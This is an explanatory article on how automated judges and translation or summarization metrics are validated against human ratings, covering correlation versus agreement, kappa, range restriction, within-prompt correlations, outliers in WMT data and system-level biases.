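# Range restriction and aggregation artifacts in validating AI judges against human ratings

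## How automated judges are checked against people

AI developers use other AI systems to score much of what their models write, because human raters are too slow and expensive to read all of it. These automated scorers, all commonly called judges, come in three kinds. A judge in the narrow sense is a large language model prompted to score an answer, say from 1 to 10, or to pick the better of two. A reward model is trained on records of people's preferences to give any output a number, which developers use to select outputs or train further models. An automated grader marks an answer against a rubric or a reference solution, often as pass or fail.

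A judge is only worth using if its scores follow those that competent people would give. Researchers check this with a validation study, in which people and the judge score the same sample of outputs and the researchers calculate how well the two sets of scores match. The human ratings are the reference labels. The measure of agreement is commonly a correlation, as Narayanan observes in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), and studies often give just one figure. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) describes teams that consider a correlation of about 0.5 high enough to rely on the judge.

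*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) contains a typical validation study. Its judge labels whether a model's response contains a particular violation from a rubric. Six annotators each labelled 30 responses, with two annotators per response, which gave 180 comparisons with the judge. The judge and the annotator agreed in 86.7% of these comparisons. The two annotators agreed with each other on 88.9% of responses, so the judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

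That conclusion is fair for those 90 responses, but the figure may not apply to other material, because it depends on the outputs, systems and raters in the sample as well as on the judge. A judge that fails on close cases can get a high figure if most of the sample is easy, and a sound judge can get a low one if the sample is almost all near-ties. Both effects are arithmetic, and they appear even in examples small enough to work by hand.

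### Correlation, agreement and kappa

Write H for the human score of an output and J for the judge's score. The Pearson correlation is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

r = Cov(J, H) / (SD(J) × SD(H))

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, and it equals 1 when the points of a scatter plot lie on a rising straight line, whatever its slope or intercept. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation with each score replaced by its rank, so it equals 1 whenever the judge ranks the outputs in the same order as the human raters.

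A judge that scores every answer two points too low gives 2, 4, 5 and 7 where people give 4, 6, 7 and 9. Both correlations are exactly 1, although every score is wrong. With a pass mark of 6, the judge would pass one answer where people would pass three. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, gives a similar example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees high. It adds that collecting more data does not help, since only random errors average out.

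Such offsets occur in practice. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) used Spearman correlation to check a judge's scores against those of three people. The judge gave outputs from GPT models an average of 3.85, while the people gave the same outputs an average of 3.52. Readers can see this gap only because the study reported both averages.

Percent agreement, the share of outputs that get the same label from both sides, exposes an offset at once: it is 0% for the judge that is always two points low. Its weakness is luck. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* gives an example of two observers who agree on 68% of cases although their ratings are statistically independent. Two raters who each said yes to a random 80% of cases would manage the same, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Cohen's kappa is the usual repair. If p is the observed agreement and c the agreement one would expect by chance,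 given how often each rater uses each label, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. *EUDAIMONIA* reports 86.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.71, which implies chance agreement of about 54%. When nearly all labels are the same, chance agreement rises and kappa can drop steeply. Plain kappa has another fault on an ordered scale: it treats ratings of 1 and 2 as just as serious a disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the distance between the ratings.

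Whether a judge passes can depend on which of these statistics is used. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) checked its judges against five experts on three scores. On the five-level score for structure, exact agreement was 66.7%, but quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.84, the highest of the three scores, so most disagreements must have been small. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of machine-written humanitarian reports, the project plan set a threshold of 0.7 without naming the statistic. All four judges met it on raw agreement, but only one did on kappa. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on both correlation and kappa. Thirty-six reached a correlation of 0.80, but nine of those did not reach the top tier on kappa.

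Medical statisticians had this argument decades earlier. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Across 17 people, the readings had a correlation of 0.94 and an average difference of only about 2 litres per minute. But Bland and Altman estimated that, for any one person, one meter could read from about 80 litres per minute below the other to 76 above it, which they called unacceptable for clinical use. They advised reporting the average difference together with this band, called the limits of agreement, and deciding beforehand how wide a band is acceptable.

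In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), human raters, who could not see the judge's scores, rated the reasoning behind 170 forecasts on a five-point scale and differed from the judge by 0.42 points on average. That figure is easier to interpret than a correlation, but it also depends on how much the ratings vary. If people give nearly every item a 4, a program that always outputs 4 will also come within a fraction of a point.

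### How the spread of the sample changes a correlation

Bland and Altman also split their 17 people at a reading of 500 litres per minute. The correlation between the meters was 0.88 below that reading and 0.90 above it, both lower than the 0.94 for everyone. They wrote that it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agree less well within each group than across the whole sample. The correlations are lower because the people within each group differ less from one another.

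A correlation comes out lower when true quality varies less in the sample than in the population of interest, an effect called range restriction. Karl Pearson described the problem in 1903, and the best-known equations for it are Thorndike's (1949), according to *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (Le and Schmidt, 2006). Psychologists who study hiring have long worked on this problem, because an employer who wants to know whether a test predicts job performance can only observe the performance of the people it hired.

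Let r be the correlation in the full population, and let u be the ratio of the new spread to the old, that is, the standard deviation of the human scores in the sample over their standard deviation in the population. The correlation in the sample is then

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

To derive r′, suppose the judge's score is a linear function of the human score plus an error whose spread is constant. If the judge's scores have a variance of 1 in the population, the human scores account for r² of it and the error for the remaining 1 − r². Multiplying the standard deviation of the human scores by u changes their part to r²u² and leaves the error's part the same. r′ is the square root of the human scores' share of the new total. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives the same relation rearranged to recover r from r′.

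For example, suppose the human scores in the population have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the judge's score is the human score plus an error with a standard deviation of 1.5. The correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores is then r = 0.80.

| Sample | Spread of human scores | u | Judge's error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.80 |
| Narrower | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
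| Near-ties | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.32 |

Every row uses the same judge. If its errors are independent and follow a bell curve, it correctly orders two answers that people score four points apart about 97% of the time, and two answers half a point apart about 59% of the time. These rates are the same in all three samples. The correlation differs between samples because they contain different proportions of far-apart and close pairs.

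The formula also covers range enhancement, where u is greater than 1 because the sample varies more than the population of interest. At u = 4, a judge's correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.78. A researcher can cause this unintentionally by adding a few broken or deliberately terrible outputs to a validation set, perhaps as a sanity check. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns of the same effect in search engine evaluation, where including more systems of varied quality can inflate the correlation even if the judge cannot tell the leading ones apart.

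Gross and Fleischman's *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* explains that the formula is exact when the relation is linear with constant error variance and selection depends on the one variable alone. The paper also applies the formula to school test data that violate both conditions. The formula's estimates of the full correlation were off by as much as 37%, even when 70% of the cases remained.

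AI judges will often violate these assumptions too. A judge using a ten-point scale can't give a score above 10, so errors near the top are unlikely to be the same size as errors in the middle. And a researcher who drops weak systems from a sample is selecting by system, which affects the quality of the answers only indirectly. Le and Schmidt think selection in their field is almost always indirect.

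Still, the formula can come close to the observed correlation. The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* uses records of people who took two American college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. Their scores on the two tests correlate at 0.66. Among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, where u is 0.51, the correlation is 0.43, and the formula predicts 0.41.

Which correlation is appropriate depends on the range of work the judge will score. The wide sample is right for a judge that must score everything from gibberish to excellent work, and a low correlation on near-ties would be misleading there. The 0.32 is the relevant figure if the judge will only compare good answers with slightly better ones.

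### Differences between prompts and differences within them

Spread has more than one source. Some prompts are hard, and every answer to them is poor; others are easy, and every answer is good. A judge can earn a high correlation by following that difference alone. The law of total covariance separates the two sources. With X standing for the prompt,

Cov(J, H) = Cov(E[J | X], E[H | X]) + E[Cov(J, H | X)]

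The first term is the covariance, across prompts, between the judge's average score and the human average score. The second is the covariance between judge and human scores among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. A pooled correlation, computed over all prompts and answers, mixes the two. Landesberg also applies the law to judges that only pick a winner from two answers, where the same mixing occurs. Landesberg defines the within-prompt correlation as the correlation between judge and human scores after subtracting each prompt's average.

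Here is an invented case in which the two parts have opposite signs.

| Prompt | Human scores of three answers | Judge's scores of the same answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8, 9, 10 | 10, 9, 8 |
| Medium | 5, 6, 7 | 7, 6, 5 |
| Hard | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2 |

The judge and the humans give the three prompts the same average scores of 9, 6 and 3, so the between-prompt covariance is the variance of those averages, which is 6. Within each prompt the judge reverses the humans' order, and the covariance is −2/3, which brings the total to 5⅓. Each set of scores has a variance of 6⅔, so the pooled correlation is 5⅓ divided by 6⅔, or 0.80. The within-prompt correlation is −1. Pairwise accuracy also looks respectable at 75%, because the judge correctly orders 27 of the 36 possible pairs of answers, but the nine it gets wrong are all the pairs that share a prompt.

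A similar effect is well known in sociology. Robinson's 1950 article *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* used the 1930 United States census to compare correlations over individuals with correlations over regional averages. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 over individuals and 0.946 over the averages of nine regions. The correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate changed sign, from 0.118 over individuals to −0.619 over regions. Immigrants were somewhat more often illiterate than the native-born, but the regions with many immigrants had less illiteracy overall.

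Robinson gave an equation that links the total, between-group and within-group correlations. Rearranged, with b(J) and b(H) for the shares of the judge's and the human variance that lie between prompts, it is

r = √(b(J) b(H)) × r(between) + √((1 − b(J))(1 − b(H))) × r(within)

In the invented case both shares are 0.9, and r = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.80. With weights like these, the pooled correlation can look good almost regardless of how the judge scores responses within a prompt.

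Statisticians call a pattern like this a Simpson reversal, in which an association in the pooled data runs the other way within every group. Edward Simpson's 1951 paper described an association that disappears when the groups are combined, as Pearl recounts in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013). The change of sign goes back to Cohen and Nagel in 1934. In their example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox*, tuberculosis killed a smaller share of white people and a smaller share of Black people in Richmond than in New York, but a larger share of the two populations combined.

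Simpson noticed that the sensible answer is sometimes in the separate tables and sometimes in the combined one, and that the numbers alone are not enough to tell which. Pearl's solution, for questions about the effect of a treatment, is to look at what causes what. When validating a judge, the choice should depend on the decision its scores will be used to make.

### Ranking systems, choosing answers and estimating rates

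People use judges to rank systems, to choose among several answers to one prompt, and to estimate rates, such as how often a model invents facts. The judge that always scores two points low and the judge that ranks the answers to every prompt in reverse order perform very differently on these tasks.

A benchmark that ranks systems averages each system's scores over many prompts, so its judge should be checked by the system-level correlation, which compares the judge's averages with the human averages. If the errors are independent, a typical error of 1.5 points on one answer shrinks to 0.075 in the mean of 400, so a judge that is close to guessing on pairs of similar answers may still separate two systems half a point apart. A constant offset in the judge's scores doesn't affect this correlation. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) found this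 tolerance of individual errors in search evaluation. Prompted language models, with agreement coefficients of only 0.32 to 0.58, were much worse than small trained classifiers at reproducing individual human labels, but the two methods' system rankings differed moderately in their correlation with the human ranking, by 0.04 to 0.09. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a finding by Brocai and Becker that would help explain this result. They found that disagreement in text ranking concentrates on pairs with small quality gaps, which limits its effect on the final order.

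However, an offset that differs between systems will not average out. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the judge rated GPT models 0.33 points higher than people did and Claude models 0.16 points higher. This widened the gap between the two families from 0.12 points in the human ratings to 0.29 in the judge's.

A judge's ranking of systems can also be stable without matching the human ranking. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) examined a common shortcut in which the judge compares every system with one fixed opponent, the anchor, instead of with every other system. For one judge, the shortcut's rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.902 with that judge's own full ranking and 0.415 with the human ranking. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so about 95% of pairs of systems matched in the first comparison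 and about 71% in the second.

Landesberg allows that pooled figures can be appropriate for only benchmarking models over many prompts. That is often right, but the invented judge with the backwards prompts shows how it can fail. Suppose one system wrote the first answer to every prompt, another the second and another the third. People give the systems averages of 5, 6 and 7. The judge gives them 7, 6 and 5, reversing their order, yet its pooled correlation is still 0.80.

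A judge's errors can matter more when it is used to choose among answers. In best-of-n selection, a model writes several answers to a prompt and the judge keeps the one it scores highest. The choice doesn't depend on how the judge rates one prompt against another, or on any offset common to all answers, so the judge that is two points low still always keeps the best answer. The backwards judge always keeps the worst one, for an average human score of 5, compared with 6 for a random choice and 7 for a perfect choice.

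The backwards judge is the better of the two for estimating a rate. Its overall average, 6, is correct, and it gives 5 points or more to six of the nine answers, as people do. The judge that scores two points low has a perfect correlation but will give a badly wrong estimate of the share of answers that pass.

Human raters need to check the label that enters the count. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) computes several rates from judge labels and explains why its six raters checked the final labels. Each final label combines several smaller decisions by a judge, and it could be wrong even if most of those decisions were correct.

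A judge that agrees only moderately with people can still be good enough for estimating an overall rate. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a judge and a human annotator agreed on 419 of 521 fields in bibliography entries, with a kappa of 0.67, below the study's benchmark of 0.70. Replacing the judge's labels with the human ones changed the overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, probably because simple text matching had settled 94.1% of all fields without the judge.

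## Translation metrics and the choice of systems compared

Machine translation researchers have long checked automatic scorers, which they call metrics, against human ratings. The best-known metric, BLEU, dates from 2002 and measures how many of a translation's short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation. Since 2007 the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a yearly competition between metrics. The competition works much like the validation of an AI judge, with that year's translation systems as the sample.

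In 2019 the raters used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how well a translation conveyed the original. The organisers standardised each rater's scores, because some people are more generous than others, and averaged them for each system, typically over 1,500 to 2,500 ratings. They then calculated the system-level Pearson correlation between these averages and each metric's scores, usually across only 10 to 15 systems per language pair.

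The leading metrics reached correlations as high as 0.9. The organisers, Ma and colleagues, then sorted the systems by human score and recalculated the correlations on smaller and smaller sets of the best ones, down to the top four. In seven of the 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as they dropped the weaker systems, and over the top four it was close to zero or negative. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) points out that researchers mostly use metrics on systems of similar quality, for example to check whether a small change has improved a system.

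### Correlations over four systems

Mathur and colleagues checked whether a possible explanation was that metrics work badly on good translations, using the four language pairs whose best systems came close to human translators. The correlation fell among the best systems for German–English and English–German, but stayed level for English–Russian and rose for English–Chinese. It also fell for English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality.

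They then calculated correlations over a sliding window of four systems, moving from the bottom of the ranking to the top. On German–English, BLEU had a correlation of 1 with the human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth, and −1 for those ranked first to fourth, although the two windows share three systems. ESIM, a neural metric, showed the opposite pattern. Larger windows gave steadier correlations, with no consistent trend from weak systems to strong ones.

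Such swings are expected with only four data points. If a metric's scores are unrelated to quality, and both the metric scores and the human ratings are normally distributed, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely over four systems, so about one such metric in ten would have a correlation above 0.8. When the systems are too close for human ratings to separate them reliably, the human ranking is also partly due to chance. Mathur and colleagues concluded that the 2019 data were too few to show whether metrics get less reliable as systems improve.

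### Two bad systems among 22

They were more worried about the high correlations. A system far worse than the rest is easy for almost any metric to spot, and a single point far from the others can dominate a Pearson correlation. To find such systems, they used a rule based on the median absolute deviation, or MAD. For human scores s,

MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|)

z = (s − median(s)) / MAD

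and they removed any system whose z was above 2.5 or below −2.5. The factor 1.483 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the scores follow a bell curve.

The mean and standard deviation would work less well, because an outlier distorts both. Suppose seven systems score 70, 71, 72, 73, 74, 75 and 40. The last is only about 2.2 standard deviations below the mean, so a cutoff of 2.5 would keep it, but it is 10.8 MADs below the median. The rule uses only the human scores. If people and the metric rate a system very differently, the metric may be wrong, and removing the system for that reason would hide the error.

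English–German had 22 systems, and the rule removed two.

| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| TER | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

The first five metrics compare a translation with a human reference. TER counts the edits needed to turn one into the other, chrF compares sequences of characters, and ESIM and YiSi-1 use a language model's numerical representations of the text. YiSi-2 compares the translation with the source sentence instead of a reference. It correctly gave the worst system a low score, but its scores for the other 20 systems were unrelated to the human scores.

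The range restriction formula can help to separate these cases. It can be rearranged as

r′ / √(1 − r′²) = u × r / √(1 − r²)

so each metric's two correlations imply a value of u, the ratio of the new spread of human scores to the old. The first five metrics give values between 0.33 and 0.39. This is roughly what one would see if the metrics were as accurate on the remaining 20 systems as before, and those systems simply varied about a third as much. With the same values of u, YiSi-2 should have fallen to about 0.65. It fell to −0.01, so range restriction cannot explain its result. The calculation is rough, since small rounding errors matter when correlations are this close to 1. A second implementation of BLEU also did worse than the formula predicts, falling from 0.92 to 0.42.

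Removing outliers doesn't always lower the correlation. On Lithuanian–English it made little difference for the reference-based metrics. On Gujarati–English most metrics scored the outlier too high, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97 and YiSi-1's from 0.92 to 1.00. The lower correlations are more informative here because they reflect a serious mistake, rating a very bad system too highly. Mathur and colleagues therefore advised against reporting only the correlation without outliers, and recommended plotting metric scores against human scores.

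In the same study, human raters found no significant difference between the two systems in more than half of the pairs where BLEU showed a statistically significant difference of up to three points. Most papers published at the time reported improvements of one or two points.

### Summaries that differ by half a point

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, found the same problem in text summarization. The standard metric there, ROUGE, measures the overlap between a machine's summary and a human one. They surveyed recent papers and found that new systems beat earlier ones by an average of 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, the version that counts single words. They then calculated Kendall's τ using only pairs of systems whose ROUGE-1 scores differed by at most 0.5 points.

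| Dataset | Systems | τ, all pairs | τ, pairs within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 16 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| REALSumm | 25 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

Excluding ties, ROUGE ordered about 86% of all REALSumm pairs the same way as the human raters, but only half of the close pairs, which is no better than chance. BERTScore, a neural metric, did better on close pairs. On SummEval, its τ was 0.77 over all pairs and 0.42 over the closest fifth.

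Choosing pairs of systems by their ROUGE scores rather than their human scores matches how people use the metric. Someone who reads that a new system gained half a point on ROUGE does not know how human raters would score it, and wants to know how far to trust the gain.

The evidence for close pairs is limited, however. On SummEval, only about 24 pairs of systems were within half a point. The human ratings, which covered 100 summaries per system, were also noisy. When Deutsch and colleagues resampled the documents, the human rankings matched each other with a τ of at most about 0.85. This noise affects the order of close systems most, so even a perfect metric would score below 1 on them. Deutsch and colleagues called the near-zero figures their best estimates and said that definitive conclusions might be difficult.

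They also thought ROUGE could still be useful over the long run. Its correlation over all pairs is positive, so a series of gains over several years probably reflects better summaries, even if many of the individual gains are not real.

### How WMT changed its measure

WMT first measured agreement between metrics and human ratings with the Spearman correlation, which penalises a metric heavily for swapping two nearly equal systems. In 2014 it switched to the Pearson correlation, which accounts for the size of the differences between systems but is sensitive to outliers. It later adopted pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric and the human raters put in the same order.

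Outliers affect pairwise accuracy much less than they affect Pearson correlation. The 22 English–German systems form 231 pairs, of which 41 include at least one of the two outliers. A metric that orders those 41 correctly and guesses on the other 190 would get 59%, compared with 50% if the outliers were left out. Including the same two systems raised YiSi-2's Pearson correlation from −0.01 to 0.92.

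Wei and Jia recommended pairwise accuracy in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021). They found that the accuracy measured on a limited set of noisy ratings was very close to its value with unlimited data. They also advised publishing an upper bound on accuracy, since noise in the human ratings should on average keep even the best metric below 100%.

Pairwise accuracy has two drawbacks. It treats a pair of systems that the human raters could barely separate the same as one with an obvious winner. It also produces many ties between metrics, because few scores are possible. For example, 11 systems form only 55 pairs, which allow at most 56 different scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compared 25 metrics on the 11 Czech–Ukrainian systems of WMT 2024. The 25 metrics had only 14 different values of Kendall's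 τ, which carries essentially the same information as pairwise accuracy.

Thompson and colleagues proposed a replacement, soft pairwise accuracy, in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024). For each pair of systems, one statistical test uses the human ratings to ask whether the first system is better, and a second test does the same with the metric's scores. Each test gives a p-value. It is near 0 if the scores clearly favour the first system, near 1 if they clearly favour the second, and about 0.5 if they cannot separate the two. The metric then earns

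credit = 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

and its soft pairwise accuracy is the average credit over all pairs.

Suppose the human p-value is 0.45 and the metric's is 0.55. The two sets of scores rank the systems in opposite orders, so ordinary pairwise accuracy gives the metric 0. Soft pairwise accuracy gives it 0.90, because neither set shows a clear difference between the systems. If the p-values are 0.01 and 0.99, both sets show a clear difference but in opposite directions, and the metric scores 0.02. If the human p-value is 0.50 and the metric's is 0.01, only the metric's scores show a clear difference, and it scores 0.51.

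WMT used this measure in 2024 and 2025. Thompson and colleagues found it more stable than pairwise accuracy when they reduced the number of systems or ratings, and in the Czech–Ukrainian comparison it gave all 25 metrics different scores. Gao and colleagues regard it as a heuristic because a p-value does not measure how large a difference is. A p-value also depends on the amount of data, so with enough ratings the p-value for every real difference would be close to 0 or 1, and the soft measure would become ordinary pairwise accuracy.

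Soft pairwise accuracy still depends on which systems take part. A metric would earn nearly full credit for the 41 easy English–German pairs.

### High-quality translations

Newer metrics are much better than BLEU, but translations have improved too. In the WMT 2023 English–German data, professional annotators found no errors in a quarter of the translations. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) used these data in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* to test how well metrics rank individual translations. The annotators had marked each error, with a penalty of 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Agrawal and colleagues counted a translation as high quality if its total penalty was below 5, which excludes any translation with a major error.

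Spearman correlations were calculated in three ways: over all translations together, among translations of the same source sentence, and among translations of the same sentence when all of them were high quality. Random subsampling kept the number of translations equal, so sample size does not explain the differences between the correlations.

| Metric | All together | Same source | Same source, all high quality |
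|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XL | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| BLEU | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The second column corresponds to a within-prompt correlation, with the source sentence as the prompt. For the three newer metrics, it is much lower than the first, so part of their pooled correlation came from telling easy sentences from hard ones. Even a metric that looked only at the source could do that to some extent. BLEU's correlation is higher in the second column. Differences between sentences seem to have been mostly noise for it, which makes sense because its designers meant it to compare translations of the same text.

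The last column has both range restriction and many ties, since the human scores all lie within a few points of each other. A low correlation there means that the metrics give little help in choosing between good translations, though they may not make larger errors on them. This matters to developers who use a metric to pick the best of several candidate translations.

GEMBA-MQM, which prompts OpenAI's GPT-4 to find errors, had the highest correlation of all the metrics tested on high-quality translations. But it often reported no errors in GPT-4's own translations when the human annotators had found some.

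### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Many of these weaknesses concern individual outputs, but a benchmark only needs each system's average score to be right. Independent errors mostly cancel in an average. If the error on one output has a standard deviation of 2 points, the error in the average of 400 outputs has a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On this view, a low correlation on individual outputs is no reason to reject a system ranking.

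*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gives some evidence that averaging helps. 151 people and a panel of three judges rated how 25 language models behaved on five traits, such as how guarded or wordy they were. The human raters agreed only modestly on single responses, with intraclass correlations (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) between 0.18 and 0.43. When the human ratings were averaged over each model's responses, their correlation with the judges' ratings averaged 0.51 across the five traits.

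The first of those figures compares people with people, while the second compares people with judges. A fairer comparison uses only the human ratings. Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into two random halves to estimate how reliable the model averages were. Reliability was higher than the agreement on single responses for four traits (0.62 against 0.43 for guardedness, for example) but lower for wordiness (0.31 against 0.42). Averaging also shrinks the real differences between responses, so it helps less when the models differ little.

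A judge's consistent preference for one system's style does not shrink when scores are averaged over more outputs. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 points to everything that system A writes, and human raters would put system B ahead by 0.1. With 400 outputs from each system and a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points per output, the judge wrongly ranks A first about 76% of the time. With 40,000 outputs from each, it makes this mistake virtually every time.

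von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, looked for biases of this kind in XCOMET, the metric with the highest correlation with human ratings at WMT 2023. They used 15 Chinese–English systems, with 1,976 segments of text scored by XCOMET for each system and human error scores for 1,177 of them. XCOMET's correlation with people on individual segments was 0.65, which is very high for this task. Yet the same XCOMET score meant different things for different systems. A score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human score of −5.2 for the system people rated best, Lan-BridgeMT, and −10.2 for the one they rated worst, NLLB-Greedy.

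To measure the effect, von Däniken and colleagues pooled all the systems and fitted a single curve that converts XCOMET scores into expected human scores. They then compared each system's converted average with its human average. The converted average was most too low for Lan-BridgeMT, by 0.82 points, and most too high for NLLB-Greedy, by 2.00. They proposed the distance between these two extremes, here 2.82 points, as a measure of how much a metric's error varies across systems.

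Some of that distance would arise even with a metric that treated every system alike. Predictions from a noisy score are pulled towards the overall average, so a pooled curve tends to overrate bad systems and underrate good ones. The changes in rank are harder to explain this way. XCOMET moved NLLB-Greedy up from 15th place to 12th and put ONLINE-M last, although people had rated ONLINE-M more than a point higher than NLLB-Greedy.

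A language-model judge can have the same problem. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* used GPT-5 to judge outputs from GPT and Claude models. The gap between the two was 0.12 points in the human ratings and 0.29 in GPT-5's ratings. GPT-5 overrated the GPT outputs by more than the Claude outputs, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Such a bias would not affect the study's main results, which compared groups of users with equal numbers of GPT and Claude models in each group, but it could distort a leaderboard that ranks GPT models against Claude models.

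The usual margins of error don't reveal a bias either. Gao and colleagues estimated differences between translation systems from the scores of GEMBA, another metric based on a language model. Their 95% confidence intervals were very narrow, but only about 30% contained the difference in human scores.

Their remedy is to have people rate some of the outputs and use those ratings to correct the metric. For two systems, they estimate the difference in human scores as

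λ × (average metric difference on unrated outputs) + average over rated outputs of (human difference − λ × metric difference)

With λ = 1, the first part is the metric's estimate and the second is the negative of its average error on the rated outputs. A constant bias appears in both parts and cancels. The value of λ sets the metric's weight, and λ = 0 leaves only the human ratings. In tests with 20 to 200 rated outputs and 800 unrated ones, the corrected intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals based on human ratings alone.

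When unrated outputs are plentiful, this reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the human and metric differences. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it by about a quarter. A metric that correlates weakly with human ratings on individual outputs therefore saves little human work, even if it ranks systems well on average.

### Leaderboards built from judges' verdicts

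Arena-Hard Auto is a benchmark that ranks language models on 500 difficult user questions. A judge compares each model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the benchmark converts the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, which estimate strength from wins and losses, as in chess. Its creators report a strong correlation between these ratings and human rankings.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, argue that Elo-style ratings make AI judges look more dependable than they are. They asked four judges to score answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. If a judge follows its rubric, the five scores should largely predict the verdict. The scores explained about 74% of the variation in verdicts for GPT-4o-mini, but only about 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning mode switched off. After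 the conversion to Elo-style ratings, the scores explained nearly 100% of the variation for GPT-4o-mini.

Feuer and colleagues see this as uncertainty that the ratings conceal. A defender of averaging could answer that the ratings are meant to remove the noise in single verdicts. But the part of a verdict that the rubric doesn't explain may not be noise, because a judge might consistently reward something people value that the five criteria leave out, or something people don't value, such as length. In Contreras's study, the judges' ratings of a model's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with its average word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings.

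Only a comparison with human rankings can distinguish these possibilities, and the result will depend on which models are included, as it did for the translation systems of 2019. A strong correlation across models of very different quality would be little evidence that the top few are ranked correctly.

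## A translation metric that never reads the translation

Differences between prompts can inflate a correlation just as differences between systems can. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) devised a direct test for this in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*. They trained metrics, which they called sentinels, on past human ratings but withheld information needed to judge a translation. The source-only metric receives only the original text, the reference-only metric receives only a human reference translation, and the candidate-only metric receives only the machine's translation, so it cannot check the meaning against anything. If a validation method ranks sentinels highly, the method is probably flawed.

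The 2024 WMT competition included all three. Its raters worked on segments, which are sentences or short paragraphs, and a translation's score was the sum of the penalties for its errors. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, compared the sentinels with the 23 other metrics on the English–German data. These are some of the Pearson correlations with the human scores:

| Metric | Input | Pooled | Average within a segment |
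|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | source, translation, reference | 0.459 | 0.404 |
| Candidate-only | translation | 0.306 | 0.298 |
| Source-only | source | 0.262 | 0 |
| Reference-only | reference | 0.246 | 0 |
| CometKiwi | source, translation | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| BERTScore | translation, reference | 0.201 | 0.229 |
| BLEU | translation, reference | 0.149 | 0.196 |

The source-only metric ranked 13th of 26 by pooled correlation. It came 14th on English–Spanish and 20th on Japanese–Chinese. Yet it gives every translation of a segment the same score, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. Correlation is undefined for constant scores, so the 0 in the last column is a convention.

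### Segments that are hard for every system

The source-only metric does well because some segments are hard for every system. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024) give the average penalties for each type of text in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, the organisers' report on the competition. Of the 19 sets of English–German translations, two of them by humans, 18 had a higher average penalty on speech transcripts than on news, social media or literary text. GPT-4 averaged 3.60 points on speech and 0.88 on social media, and the weaker Llama 3 70B averaged 7.08 and 2.28.

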